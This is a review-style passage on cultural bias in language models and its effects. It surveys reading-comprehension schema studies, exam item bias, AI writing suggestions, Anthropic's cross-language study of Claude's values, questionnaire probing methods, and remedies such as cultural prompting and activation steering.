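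The English of researchers with different first languages appears to have been converging before chatbots. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained a program to guess researchers' first languages from their English abstracts, with American and British English among the eight options. It was right for 72.8% of abstracts published up to 2015, 65.0% of those from 2016 to 2022 and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and it coincided with improvements in machine translation. The sample was small, and Utami and Sasano inferred first languages from names and workplaces.

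But language change cannot explain all the differences. Guo and colleagues compared models with recent Wikipedia articles, so any English habits that French and Chinese editors have picked up are already in the baseline. The objection is stronger against Valentini and colleagues, who used speeches from 1996 to 2012. Some of what their program labeled as translationese could be newer German.

Models can also shift writing toward American English much further than it had shifted on its own. When GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts from before 2016, the share of British abstracts that Utami and Sasano's program recognised as British fell from 56% to 11%, and the number it labelled American roughly doubled. Few researchers have a model rewrite every sentence, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to current practice.

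The argument from language change also supports keeping the expressions that models delete. Indian English itself came from contact between languages, and "prepone" is as legitimate a product of such contact as an English turn of phrase in German. Erdocia, who works in Dublin, uses the Irish phrase "avail of", and both software and human reviewers tell him to correct it. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), a model edited a learner's essay and removed several uses of the opening "As we know", which fits Indian English and is grammatical. When speakers drop such phrases themselves, the language is changing, but that is harder to say when software removes them from a text whose author asked only for help with grammar.

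### Natural wording with foreign content

A score for naturalness is a poor substitute for checking which names, foods and customs a text mentions. If a model explained vaccines through baseball in perfect German, Valentini and colleagues' program would class the text as native, because they deliberately chose features that don't depend on the subject. Guo and colleagues also limit their claims to linguistic form. A clumsy Chinese sentence can still describe a Chinese festival accurately.

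Model text can also sound unnatural for reasons other than the influence of English. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), Japanese readers compared news articles by people and by models, and noticed that the models often used the polite *desu/masu* verb endings, while Japanese newspapers use a plainer style. English has no such endings to copy, so the models probably just used the wrong style for news.

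English-influenced wording and culture-bound references could have a common cause, since training text that is mostly English is also likely to contain many American subjects. None of these studies measured both in the same texts, so it is unknown whether a model whose wording is more influenced by English also uses more baseball analogies.

Forms of address are an exception, because the wording itself carries the cultural assumption. If an Indian employee writes "Respected Sir" and a model changes it to "Hello", the new greeting implies that the recipient is an equal, which the employee may not have intended, even though the email has no grammatical mistake or foreign reference.

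## Studies of readers, students and writers

To find out how baseball analogies or translated phrases affect readers' understanding, researchers have to give people the text and test their comprehension. Counting the phrases isn't enough, because someone who has never watched baseball may skip the analogy and understand the rest, or may misunderstand the whole explanation. Researchers ran such tests with letters, lectures and exams long before chatbots existed.

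### Reading about other people's customs

In the best-known experiment, from *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension* (Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson, 1978), adults from India and the United States read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. After each letter, they did another task to clear their short-term memory, then rewrote the letter from memory as closely as they could.

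Each group read the letter about its own culture faster and remembered more of it. A difference in difficulty between the letters can't explain this, because both groups read both letters and would both have done worse on the harder one.

The readers also added details to the familiar letter that fitted the custom but were not in the text, and they made more serious errors about the foreign one. Steffensen (1981), in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*, attributes this to schemas, people's organised background knowledge about kinds of events. The Indian letter contains the words "the marriage was arranged only a month ago". An Indian reader would recognise a traditional marriage between families, while an American might think that the wedding had been planned at short notice. The American would have no reason to look up "arranged", because it is an ordinary English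 word.

A later experiment with spoken stories gives a better idea of the effect's size. Steffensen and Colker (1982), in *The Effect of Cultural Knowledge on Memory and Language*, read two 346-word stories about illness to 15 Aboriginal women from a settlement in Australia's Northern Territory and 15 white American women from Illinois. In one story, a mother takes her son to the doctor after he eats a bad egg sandwich. In the other, a sacred animal leaves bones inside a man's body, and an Aboriginal healer brushes them out with a branch.

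The American women recalled 27% of the points in the Western story and 15% of those in the Aboriginal one. They distorted an average of 6.5 points in the Aboriginal story, often by turning them into Western medicine. One remembered that the man had caught a disease from an animal and had trouble with his bones. In the story the man drinks blood given by other men, but some of the Americans recalled a transfusion. The women also filled gaps in the Western story from their own schemas. Six recalled that the mother had phoned for an appointment, which the story never mentions.

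The Aboriginal women knew more about Western medicine than the Americans knew about Aboriginal medicine, but some still misunderstood the Western story. One thought the boy was ill because he was starving. Steffensen and Colker link such errors to the health workers' emphasis on malnutrition.

Recall is an imperfect measure of understanding. The Aboriginal women recalled less of their own story than the Americans did of theirs, probably because some were embarrassed to repeat beliefs that Westerners had ridiculed. In about half of the matched pairs, the American also had more schooling. A single unfamiliar reference probably harms understanding less than the Aboriginal story did, since almost everything in that story depended on beliefs the Americans had never encountered, while a reader who can't follow a comparison with spring training still has the rest of the vaccine answer.

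People from the same country can misread one another in this way too. Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981), in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*, gave American eighth-graders a story about "sounding", a ritual exchange of insults that was common among Black teenagers in cities. Inner-city Black pupils were much more likely to recognise the game than rural white pupils, who tended to read it as a fight. The story contained the phrase "the dozens were flying", where "the dozens" means the insults. One white pupil recalled that "the fists were flying by the dozens".

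Researchers often write such passages to bring out a difference, so Steffensen also looked for an example in ordinary reading and chose Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim*, about a young lecturer at an English university. In her account, British readers see a conflict between social classes, while American academics see a man trying to get tenure. She did not test this, but it illustrates how readers can finish a whole book without noticing that they have missed something.

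*Background Knowledge, Linguistic Complexity, and Second-Language Reading Comprehension* studied third-graders learning to read Dutch, some of them as a second language. It also used existing texts, in this case from the children's reading curricula, rather than specially written passages. It found that cultural familiarity improved both comprehension and reading efficiency.

### Metaphors in university lectures

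The linguist Jeannette Littlemore taught academic English at a British university and went to lectures with international students to see what they found difficult. *The Misinterpretation of Metaphors by International Students at a British University* (Littlemore, 2004) describes how often the lecturers used metaphors and how seriously the students misunderstood them.

An earlier study, Littlemore (2001), *The use of metaphor in university lectures*, was set in a department of international development. The lecturers used metaphors mainly to evaluate things, and the overseas students interpreted them quite differently, tending to pick up the wrong associations of each metaphor's source. In a lecture on policy, a student who makes this kind of mistake may write down all the facts and still get the lecturer's opinion of the policy wrong.

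In *Difficulties in Metaphor Comprehension Faced by International Students* (Littlemore, Chen and colleagues, 2011), students whose first language was not English marked the words and phrases they found difficult in extracts from four lectures. *Crossing the cultural bridge*, a later paper on second-language readers, reports that 40% of these items were metaphors and estimates that metaphors make up at most about 20% of ordinary language. The two figures come from different kinds of text and ways of counting, but they suggest that metaphors cause more difficulty than their frequency would predict.

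Littlemore and colleagues also counted how many of the difficult items contained only words that the students knew. A dictionary is little help with these. Students marked only the difficulties they noticed, so any metaphor they confidently misunderstood would go unmarked.

Chen and Lai (2013), in *The influence of cultural universality and specificity on EFL learners' comprehension*, asked 28 Taiwanese learners of English to translate 12 figurative sentences into Chinese. The learners did best where the two languages overlapped. This fits the theory that people can follow an analogy when they already know its source, but 12 sentences are too few to show which metaphors are safe to use.

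Metaphors can still be useful in teaching. Littlemore, MacArthur and colleagues studied conversations between lecturers and international students at a British and a Spanish university. They found both successful and unsuccessful uses of metaphor and gesture, and recommended ways to use metaphor better in tutorials. A lecturer who sees that a student is puzzled can try again, but Steffensen points out that writers have no such chance to correct a misunderstanding. Chatbot users can ask what a comparison means, but only if they realise they have not understood it.

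### Comparing equally able people on one exam question

Suppose that an exam question mentions baseball and students from one country do worse on it than students from another. Baseball may be the reason, or the first group may have learned less mathematics and done worse on every question. Test developers separate the two by checking for differential item functioning. A question has this fault if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly, depending on their group:

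> P(correct | ability, group A) ≠ P(correct | ability, group B)

Nobody can observe ability directly, so test developers usually compare students with the same total score. In the following invented example, 100 students from each group take a test. Question 1 is a plain sum, and question 2 puts a similar sum in a baseball game.

| Score on the whole test | Group | Students | Question 1 correct | Question 2 correct |
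|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | 80 | 60 (75%) | 64 (80%) |
| High | B | 20 | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) |
| Low | A | 20 | 5 (25%) | 8 (40%) |
| Low | B | 80 | 20 (25%) | 16 (20%) |

On question 1, 65% of group A and 35% of group B answer correctly. Students with similar scores do equally well whichever group they belong to, so the gap arises only because group A has more high scorers, not from the question itself. On question 2, group A leads by 20 percentage points among both high and low scorers, so something about the question puts group B at a disadvantage.

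A common way to express the size of the effect is an odds ratio. Among high scorers in group A, 64 students answered question 2 correctly and 16 did not, so the odds are 64/16, or 4. In group B they are 12/8, or 1.5. The ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7, and the low scorers give the same figure. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the American SAT for many years, converts the ratio to its own scale:

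> D = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

Here D is about −2.3. ETS treats values beyond ±1.5 as large if they are also statistically reliable, and would normally keep a question with a large value out of a test.

The method uses the total score as its standard of ability, so it can miss bias that affects the whole test. If every question were about baseball, the total would be unfair to group B too, and no single question would stand out. A flagged question can also be fair, since the groups may differ in a skill the test is meant to measure.

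### The regatta question

The most famous example of a culturally biased exam question is an analogy from an old version of the SAT. It asked which pair of words had the same relationship as "runner" and "marathon", and the answer was "oarsman" and "regatta". A regatta is a series of boat races, and critics said the question favoured students from wealthy families, who were more likely to know about rowing. According to widely quoted figures, 53% of white students answered correctly, compared with 22% of Black students.

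Like the 65% and 35% for question 1 in the example, those percentages don't compare students with similar total scores, so they don't demonstrate differential item functioning on their own. The question may well have been unfair, and it certainly tested knowledge of a word from an expensive sport as well as the ability to compare relationships. But a single question could change a student's score by only about ten points on a scale from 200 to 800.

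Researchers disagree about whether such questions affect overall scores. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray replied to critics of the regatta question that the gap between Black and white test-takers was usually wider on questions with no obvious cultural content. However, a reader checking a test for cultural content will notice "regatta" and may overlook ordinary words that people use differently.

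Roy Freedle, who had worked at ETS, reported in the *Harvard Educational Review* in 2003 that among students with the same scores, Black students did slightly worse than white students on easy verbal questions and slightly better on hard ones. He suggested that easy questions use everyday words whose meanings vary between communities, while hard ones use rare words that people mostly learn at school. He estimated that scoring only the hard questions would reduce the average gap by a third and raise some students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points.

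ETS researchers objected that Freedle's data were old and that guessing could explain the pattern. If hardly anyone knows the answer to a hard question, nearly everyone guesses, and the groups get similar results. In 2010, Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson found the pattern again in newer data for Black students on verbal questions. Their finding makes Freedle's observation harder to dismiss, but it doesn't establish his much larger claim about scores, because small differences on many questions, some in each direction, need not add up to hundreds of points.

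### Unfamiliar settings in mathematics problems

Suchdev and Lovato warn that unfamiliar settings use up pupils' working memory. They base this mainly on cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. They tested models, not pupils. The theory gives a reason to expect pupils to perform worse but doesn't predict how many marks they will lose.

The loss probably depends on whether the pupil needs to understand the reference to solve the problem. A pupil who has never seen a lemonade stand can still subtract the price of the lemons from the money earned, but one working out how many quarters make three dollars must know that a quarter is worth 25 cents. The most important references to change are therefore those that rely on a number or rule the problem doesn't state, even if others look more foreign.

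### GPT-4o's analogies in a Chinese high school

In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether analogies from a model help students. They asked GPT-4o for three analogies for each of ten ideas in Chinese physics and biology textbooks. Only 16 of the 30 were free of errors, and adding rules to the prompt did not raise that share. When GPT-4o chose the best analogy for each idea, six of the ten choices were correct.

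The researchers then tested 49 first-year students, aged 15 to 17, on four ideas they had not yet studied. One group received textbook explanations, and the other received the same explanations with a GPT-4o analogy before each. The students answered 20 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. After the researchers removed incomplete papers, each group had 22 students.

The students with analogies did better in biology (p = 0.042) but not in physics. Shao and colleagues had deliberately included a flawed analogy, about nuclear fission and fusion, as one of the two in physics. The biology result only just met the usual standard of significance, and the researchers ran many other tests on the same papers. The group with analogies also had more to read. One student said the analogies gave an overview and helped identify key terms, but a short summary might have done this equally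 well.

A correct analogy could also mislead. On one question about the immune system, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower in the group with analogies. The textbook explained that B cells recognise foreign substances and that plasma cells release antibodies against them. The analogy covered only the release of antibodies, and some students concluded that plasma cells were the ones that recognise foreign substances. Two of the students interviewed said they had read the analogy first and returned to the textbook only if the answer was still unclear. Students with analogies were more confident in both subjects, but confidence had almost no relation to accuracy.

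In the second part of the study, a physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught two classes of 25 students for a week, using GPT-4o's analogies in one class and their normal methods in the other. The physics teacher chose two of the four analogies offered and the biology teacher four of nine, and together they edited three. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework assignment. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the teachers knew which class had the analogies and there was only one class of each kind.

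Shao and colleagues did not test whether the analogies suited the students' culture. All the students attended one Chinese school, and the study did not compare local analogies with foreign ones. The prompt asked for everyday objects familiar to students, and the paper mentions cultural context only as something future systems should consider.

Two details suggest that familiarity mattered to the teachers. When GPT-4o compared a method of calculation to a jigsaw puzzle, the physics teacher changed the puzzle to the pixels on a screen because students knew screens better. Later, six teachers tried a tool that generated analogies. To explain phase difference, or how far two waves are out of step, it suggested students who do "radio gymnastics" faster or slower than their classmates. Chinese schools do these exercises together to a broadcast. One physics teacher was delighted because his class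 came straight after them.

It is still unknown whether he was right to be delighted, because nobody seems to have tested whether replacing a model's culture-bound analogy with a local one improves understanding. A test could use the same design as the wedding letters. Students in Shanghai and Ohio would read about phase difference, some with the gymnastics analogy, some with a marching band at an American football game, and some with no analogy. If familiarity helps, the Shanghai students should learn more from the gymnastics and the Ohio students more from the band. If both groups learn equally well from both, replacing the analogy may make readers more comfortable without helping them understand.

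### Writing with a model's suggestions

A writing assistant can put foreign references into the user's own text. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key.

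The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. None of the Indian participants wrote about the first celebrity it suggested.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
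| Program guesses the writer's country correctly, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program guesses the writer's country correctly, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

The researchers measured similarity with embeddings. Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the increase comes from everyone using the same assistant. But the suggestions moved the Indians' texts towards unaided American writing more than they moved the Americans' texts towards unaided Indian writing, although both effects were small. The significance tests make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent evidence when each text appears in many pairs.

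The emails are the most interesting case, since writers have little reason to mention a festival or a dish in them. Among people who had suggestions, 55% were Indian, so always guessing "Indian" would have been nearly as accurate as the program that read their emails. The suggestions had apparently removed most of the difference in how the two groups address a boss. Better grammar was probably not the main reason, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

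Suggestions cut the time per text by 35% for the Indians and 30% for the Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet Agarwal and colleagues write in their summary that the Americans gained more. They base this claim on a different measure, each person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions the person accepted. The Indians scored lower because they accepted more suggestions. But the measure includes the speed a person would have had without help, so it doesn't show how much time each suggestion saved. The Indians' edits are better evidence that they had extra work. They changed or deleted an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for the Americans, though this difference is small.

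Agarwal and colleagues compared the cultural detail in Indian participants' texts on the same subjects. One person writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, also mentioned lamps but added stock phrases about family gatherings and happiness. On biryani, a rice dish, an unaided writer described a Malabar recipe with nutmeg, served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while a writer with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate a pattern and give no count of how many details were lost.

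Changes in what people chose to write about were too small to mean much. Three of the texts Indians wrote with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food, and none of those they wrote without suggestions did. The share for Christmas rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%. On one measure, suggestions added variety, as the Indians' texts used a wider range of words with suggestions than without, about as wide as the Americans'.

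Different people wrote with and without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how any one writer changed. The participants also earned two dollars for finishing, which gave them a reason to accept whatever was quickest. They might be more careful in an email to a real boss. Agarwal and colleagues recommend having the same people write under both conditions and repeating the experiment in other countries. A newer model and languages other than English would also be worth testing, since an Indian writing about Diwali in Hindi might get quite different suggestions.

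## Surveys of users and records from deployed chatbots

Records of ordinary chatbot use show what people ask when they want an answer for themselves, and how the model replies, whereas in an experiment the researchers choose the topics. The main comparison of such records across languages is Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude.

### Claude in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something with no single right answer, such as whether to take a new job. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude versions and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

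The researchers began with 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, had found in earlier conversations. A value here is any consideration about what is good or desirable that an answer states or shows, from honesty to brevity. The researchers grouped these by hand into 339 broader values, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical method then combined values that tend to occur together into four axes, such as one from warmth to rigor. In simplified form, a conversation's position on an axis is a weighted sum:

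> position = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₃₃₉v₃₃₉

Each v is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w is the value's weight on that axis. Suppose encouragement and positivity each have a weight of +1, accuracy has a weight of −1, and all other values have a weight of 0. An answer with all three values scores 1, and an answer with only accuracy scores −1. The researchers averaged the positions for each language, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

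| Axis | Languages nearest one end | Languages nearest the other |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigor | Warmth: Hindi, Arabic | Rigor: English, Russian |
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Candor: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed people's ideas in Hindi and Arabic, while in English and Russian it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of how good it is. English and Russian are at the same end of the warmth axis, so the results don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western languages.

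The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments, compared with about 1% for four unrelated values out of 339. Language accounts for only part of that 15%.

Claude's role as the labeller is a bigger concern. The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, identifies the labeller as Sonnet 4.6, also one of the three models compared. Hindi has several words for "you", and a labeller that wrongly counted the polite one as warmth would find more warmth in Hindi even if the advice were identical. Anthropic checked some labels by hand and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out a remaining bias.

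The adjustment for users' values can also remove differences that users experience. If Hindi speakers write more warmly and Claude replies in kind, the adjusted results leave out that part of the difference. The study is therefore better at showing whether Claude treats similar requests differently than at showing how warm its answers are in each language.

Anthropic does not know what causes these differences or how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may have learned different conversational norms, or its training may have worked less consistently in languages with less text. Affirming someone's idea before criticising it may be good manners in Hindi, but if Claude pointed out a flaw in a business plan to a Russian speaker and not to a Hindi speaker, the Hindi speaker would get worse advice. Anthropic has not yet measured how these differences affect users.

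### What users say

Cohere, which sells multilingual models, ran an anonymous online survey of 81 volunteers from more than 22 countries, recruited through social media and research contacts (*Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI*, 2026). Of these, 63% said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38% rated its understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10.

One Korean participant found that answers were sometimes "too generic or Western-centric". People who wrote in Hindi or Punjabi reported that AI defaulted to Western norms in social situations, which could make its replies seem unnatural or even impolite. These reports are compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude was especially warm in Hindi, because Anthropic counted humour and playfulness as part of warmth, and these can be rude when the reader expects formality. Cohere's participants also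 didn't have to say which model they had used, so they may have been describing other models.

In an Egyptian example closer to the vaccine answer, a participant asked in English for the average cost of a wedding and got estimates that had nothing to do with costs in Egypt. This resembles the American default that Mor-Lan and colleagues found with questions that named no country, though the participant did not say which country the estimates fitted. Another participant could not get an answer about the number 11 tram when asking in Kajkavian, a regional form of Croatian, but could ask in English about a Toronto transit line by any of its nicknames and get the right information.

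These examples are more useful than the percentages. The survey averaged fewer than four people per country, and half the respondents worked in technology or engineering. People who feel strongly about the subject were probably more likely to volunteer. 85% used AI at least daily, so one bad answer among hundreds would put someone in the 63%. Cohere also reports that 67% expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but this includes everyone who chose 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale. The company has a commercial reason to present the problem as serious.

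Most participants had a first language other than English, and 89.5% of this group said they switched to another language when using AI, usually English, mainly because they expected better answers. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) offers some evidence from actual conversations. Students in Curaçao and Aruba talked to a chatbot that opened in English, and mostly replied in English. When the subject changed from university life to local food and traditions, the share of messages in Spanish or Papiamentu, a local creole, rose from 15% to 24%. The increase was statistically significant only with the GPT model.

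People who switch to English for explanations may lose some of the benefit of a model that adapts to their language. If a Korean student asks about vaccines in English, the model lacks a clue that could have led it to use a Korean example. Switching also complicates Anthropic's comparison, because English conversations come from people all over the world.

### Advice about family and education in Indonesia

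Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, decided to test ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini after ChatGPT advised his Indonesian friend to put his own preferences ahead of his family's. Besides *malu*, Barkin asked about education (*pendidikan*) in both English and Indonesian. The answers in both languages focused on personal development, critical thinking and preparation for work, and largely left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian educational traditions have long emphasised.

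Barkin uses the term "epistemological persistence" to mean that a model keeps its Western assumptions when it changes language. He predicts that AI will speak with a "predominantly elite, secular, and American voice", according to the University of Puget Sound, where he teaches. As an exception, his article mentions that Chinese models asked about a disagreement at work tend to recommend silence or indirect wording, while Western ones recommend raising the matter directly in private.

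Anthropic's results don't settle whether Barkin is right, because the two studies examine different things. Claude can be warmer in one language than another and still give the same advice about family. Its answers in Indonesian leaned furthest towards "execution", meaning polish and confidence, but a polished answer could tell a son either to set boundaries or to ask an uncle to mediate.

Barkin's expertise makes his interpretation worth taking seriously, but expectations of education also vary within Indonesia. Some Indonesian parents and officials would surely mention critical thinking and jobs. Asking a range of Indonesians the same questions would show how much is missing from the models' answers.

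### Giving models a questionnaire

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of adults in many countries about family, religion, work and politics, and researchers often give the same questions to models. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, instead asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and named no country. GPT-3.5 then labelled each invented reply as for or against.

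If a model prompted in Danish invents seven people who think abortion can be justified and three who don't, its score on that topic is 0.7. The researchers calculated such scores for many topics and measured their rank correlation with the shares of real Danes and of real Americans in favour.

The highest correlations were only about 0.4. Correlations between real countries were much higher, mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, though the researchers used a slightly different formula for those. The lean toward American opinion depended on the language. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local opinion in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

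The models were also inconsistent. When Rystrøm and colleagues asked about the same topic with different prompts, the models' scores varied more than those from repeated samples of real people. A model's consistency was a better predictor of how well it matched local opinion than its ability in the language was. Some of the apparent cultural mismatch may therefore be noise.

### Answers that change with the format

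Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much small changes to a questionnaire affect models' answers. They gave five models 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the options, or had the models answer with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A researcher who listed "very important" last instead of first could reach a different conclusion about which country a model resembles.

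Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made GPT-4o choose between people from two countries, it also showed preferences, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. The forced choice may have created a preference that the model would not otherwise have expressed, although forcing a choice can reveal a hidden default in other cases. They also found that telling models which culture to represent did not reliably make their answers resemble those of people from that culture.

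People's answers also depend on how a survey presents its questions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges this but argues that a model's answers should not change drastically when a question's meaning stays the same. Khan and colleagues themselves do not consider such tests fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

Later work suggests that the general Western lean is more reliable than any one model's score. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten questions and calculated a ratio for each model and question:

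> noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread across models

Noise was larger than the typical difference between models (a ratio above 1) in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model as far on a map of cultural values as the distance between some countries. Yet all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in the half associated with self-expression, where Western countries tend to be.

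The two results are compatible because the ratio compares models with one another. If every model leans the same way, they differ little and the ratio can be high despite the shared lean. But half a map covers a broad area. All the questions were also in English, even those for models made in China, so the result is weak evidence about what a Chinese user would see.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) offer another partial reply in *GYROval*. They gave 20 models 225 scenarios with two reasonable choices each, and found that the models kept roughly the same ranking across topics, roles and two languages, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. With a stable ranking, a researcher could say that one model is more secular than another. But Didenko and colleagues did not test reordering the options or rewording the prompts, the changes that had caused the most trouble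 for Khan and colleagues. They also had no human answers for comparison, so they could not show which country a model resembles.

Better survey methods can reduce the noise. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends letting models reason before they answer, sampling dozens of answers to each question and using several measures of similarity. These methods still would not show that a model's questionnaire answers match its behavior in conversation. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of open models in which the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to everyday situations was only 0.04. Records of conversations are much more useful for predicting what advice people will get.

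### Examples and idioms in real conversations

No published study of real chatbot use seems to count the examples, analogies or idioms in the answers. Anthropic's study draws on real use, but its four axes describe only values and tone. They would not show, for example, that a warm answer in Hindi and a rigorous one in Russian both compared vaccines to spring training in American baseball.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations identified as Australian in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The conversations related to Australia often mentioned its laws, schools, companies and public services. Real users therefore often supply the local clues that experiments leave out when testing which country a model assumes by default. But the analysis sorted conversations by features such as topic and purpose,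 so it can't show whether ChatGPT, for example, explained an Australian pension by comparing it to an American one.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) used WildChat to measure how far users and ChatGPT adopt each other's words. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.442 for nouns and users scored 0.141, partly because an answer has to repeat some of the question's nouns. A user who mentions Diwali will probably see it in the reply, but that does not show which festival the model would have chosen otherwise.

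Ceron and colleagues came closer by counting unprompted American assumptions in answers to real questions, but they grouped laws, institutions and customs together and did not count analogies or idioms separately.

Anthropic's existing tool for labeling the values Claude expresses could do much of the counting. It already writes a short description of how Claude expressed each value. With a different prompt, it could record each analogy's source, the places where people would know it and whether the user had mentioned it first. Readers from several countries would need to check a sample of whole conversations, including those where the tool found nothing, because a model that treats Thanksgiving as an ordinary date might not flag a reference to it.

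## Trials of remedies: prompts, personalisation and further training

Researchers have tried remedies ranging from a one-sentence prompt that tells the model where the reader lives to retraining, which takes expertise, computing time and suitable text. Most of the trials measured facts, names or opinions, and very few looked at the examples in explanations. A remedy may therefore correct what a model says about Mexico's currency but not stop it using baseball to explain vaccines.

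### Telling the model the place

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested whether models still default to American answers when the prompt names another locale. They repeated LocQA with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" and calculated the share of each model's remaining errors that were the American answer. This share tended to be higher in more accurate models (r = 0.49), and the correlation was stronger among models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly (r = 0.64). The researchers conclude that greater ability does not remove the tendency to give American answers.

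But a larger share of fewer errors can still mean fewer American answers. Suppose one model gets 75 of 100 questions right and a fifth of its errors are American, while another gets 95 right and two-fifths of its errors are American. The first gives five American answers and the second gives two. The judge was also told to record an American answer even if a reply mentioned it only for comparison, which could inflate the share. The result helps explain the errors that remain after a user names a place, but it doesn't show that naming the place fails.

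Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much naming the place helps. They gave seven models questions with one American answer and one local answer, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". The questions were in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with or without a statement such as "I live in Turkey". Their main measure was:

> gap = P(local answer, English question with the country stated) − P(local answer, translated question with no country)

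The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. It averaged 35 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B, and reached 68 points in Bengali for a small Aya model designed to be multilingual. Part of the gap may come from the difference in language rather than from stating the country, because the formula also compares English with another language. A model that performs poorly in Bengali would have a large gap even if stating the user's country had no effect on its answers.

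The researchers often did not need a full statement, because the gap shrank greatly when they put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, city or currency. Users often include such words without thinking, but these words could also mislead a model, for example when someone in Ohio mentions rupees because they are planning a holiday in India.

### Cultural prompting and its cost

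Cultural prompting means telling a model which country or culture to write for or from, most simply by naming a country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues proposed it in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024) to reduce bias in the values that models express, but it did not work reliably in later tests by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell.

Stories are closer to examples and analogies than questionnaires are, and cultural prompting can make them less varied and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and used embeddings to measure how similar the stories were. Stating the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance. These increases are small, but they are consistent with Gemini's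 metaphors about death, 17 of which used nearly identical Indian clay pots. A model judge also rated the stories as more stereotyped when the prompt stated the country.

As an alternative, the researchers tried steering. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's internal state for prompts with and without a statement of where the user lived, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added the difference to the model's state while it was writing:

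> v = average state with the country − average state without it
>
> new state = old state + αv

α sets the strength of the steering. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer when the question's language was the only clue to the country, when the researchers steered the model, and when the prompt stated the country.

| Questions | Language only | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
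| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Personal names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
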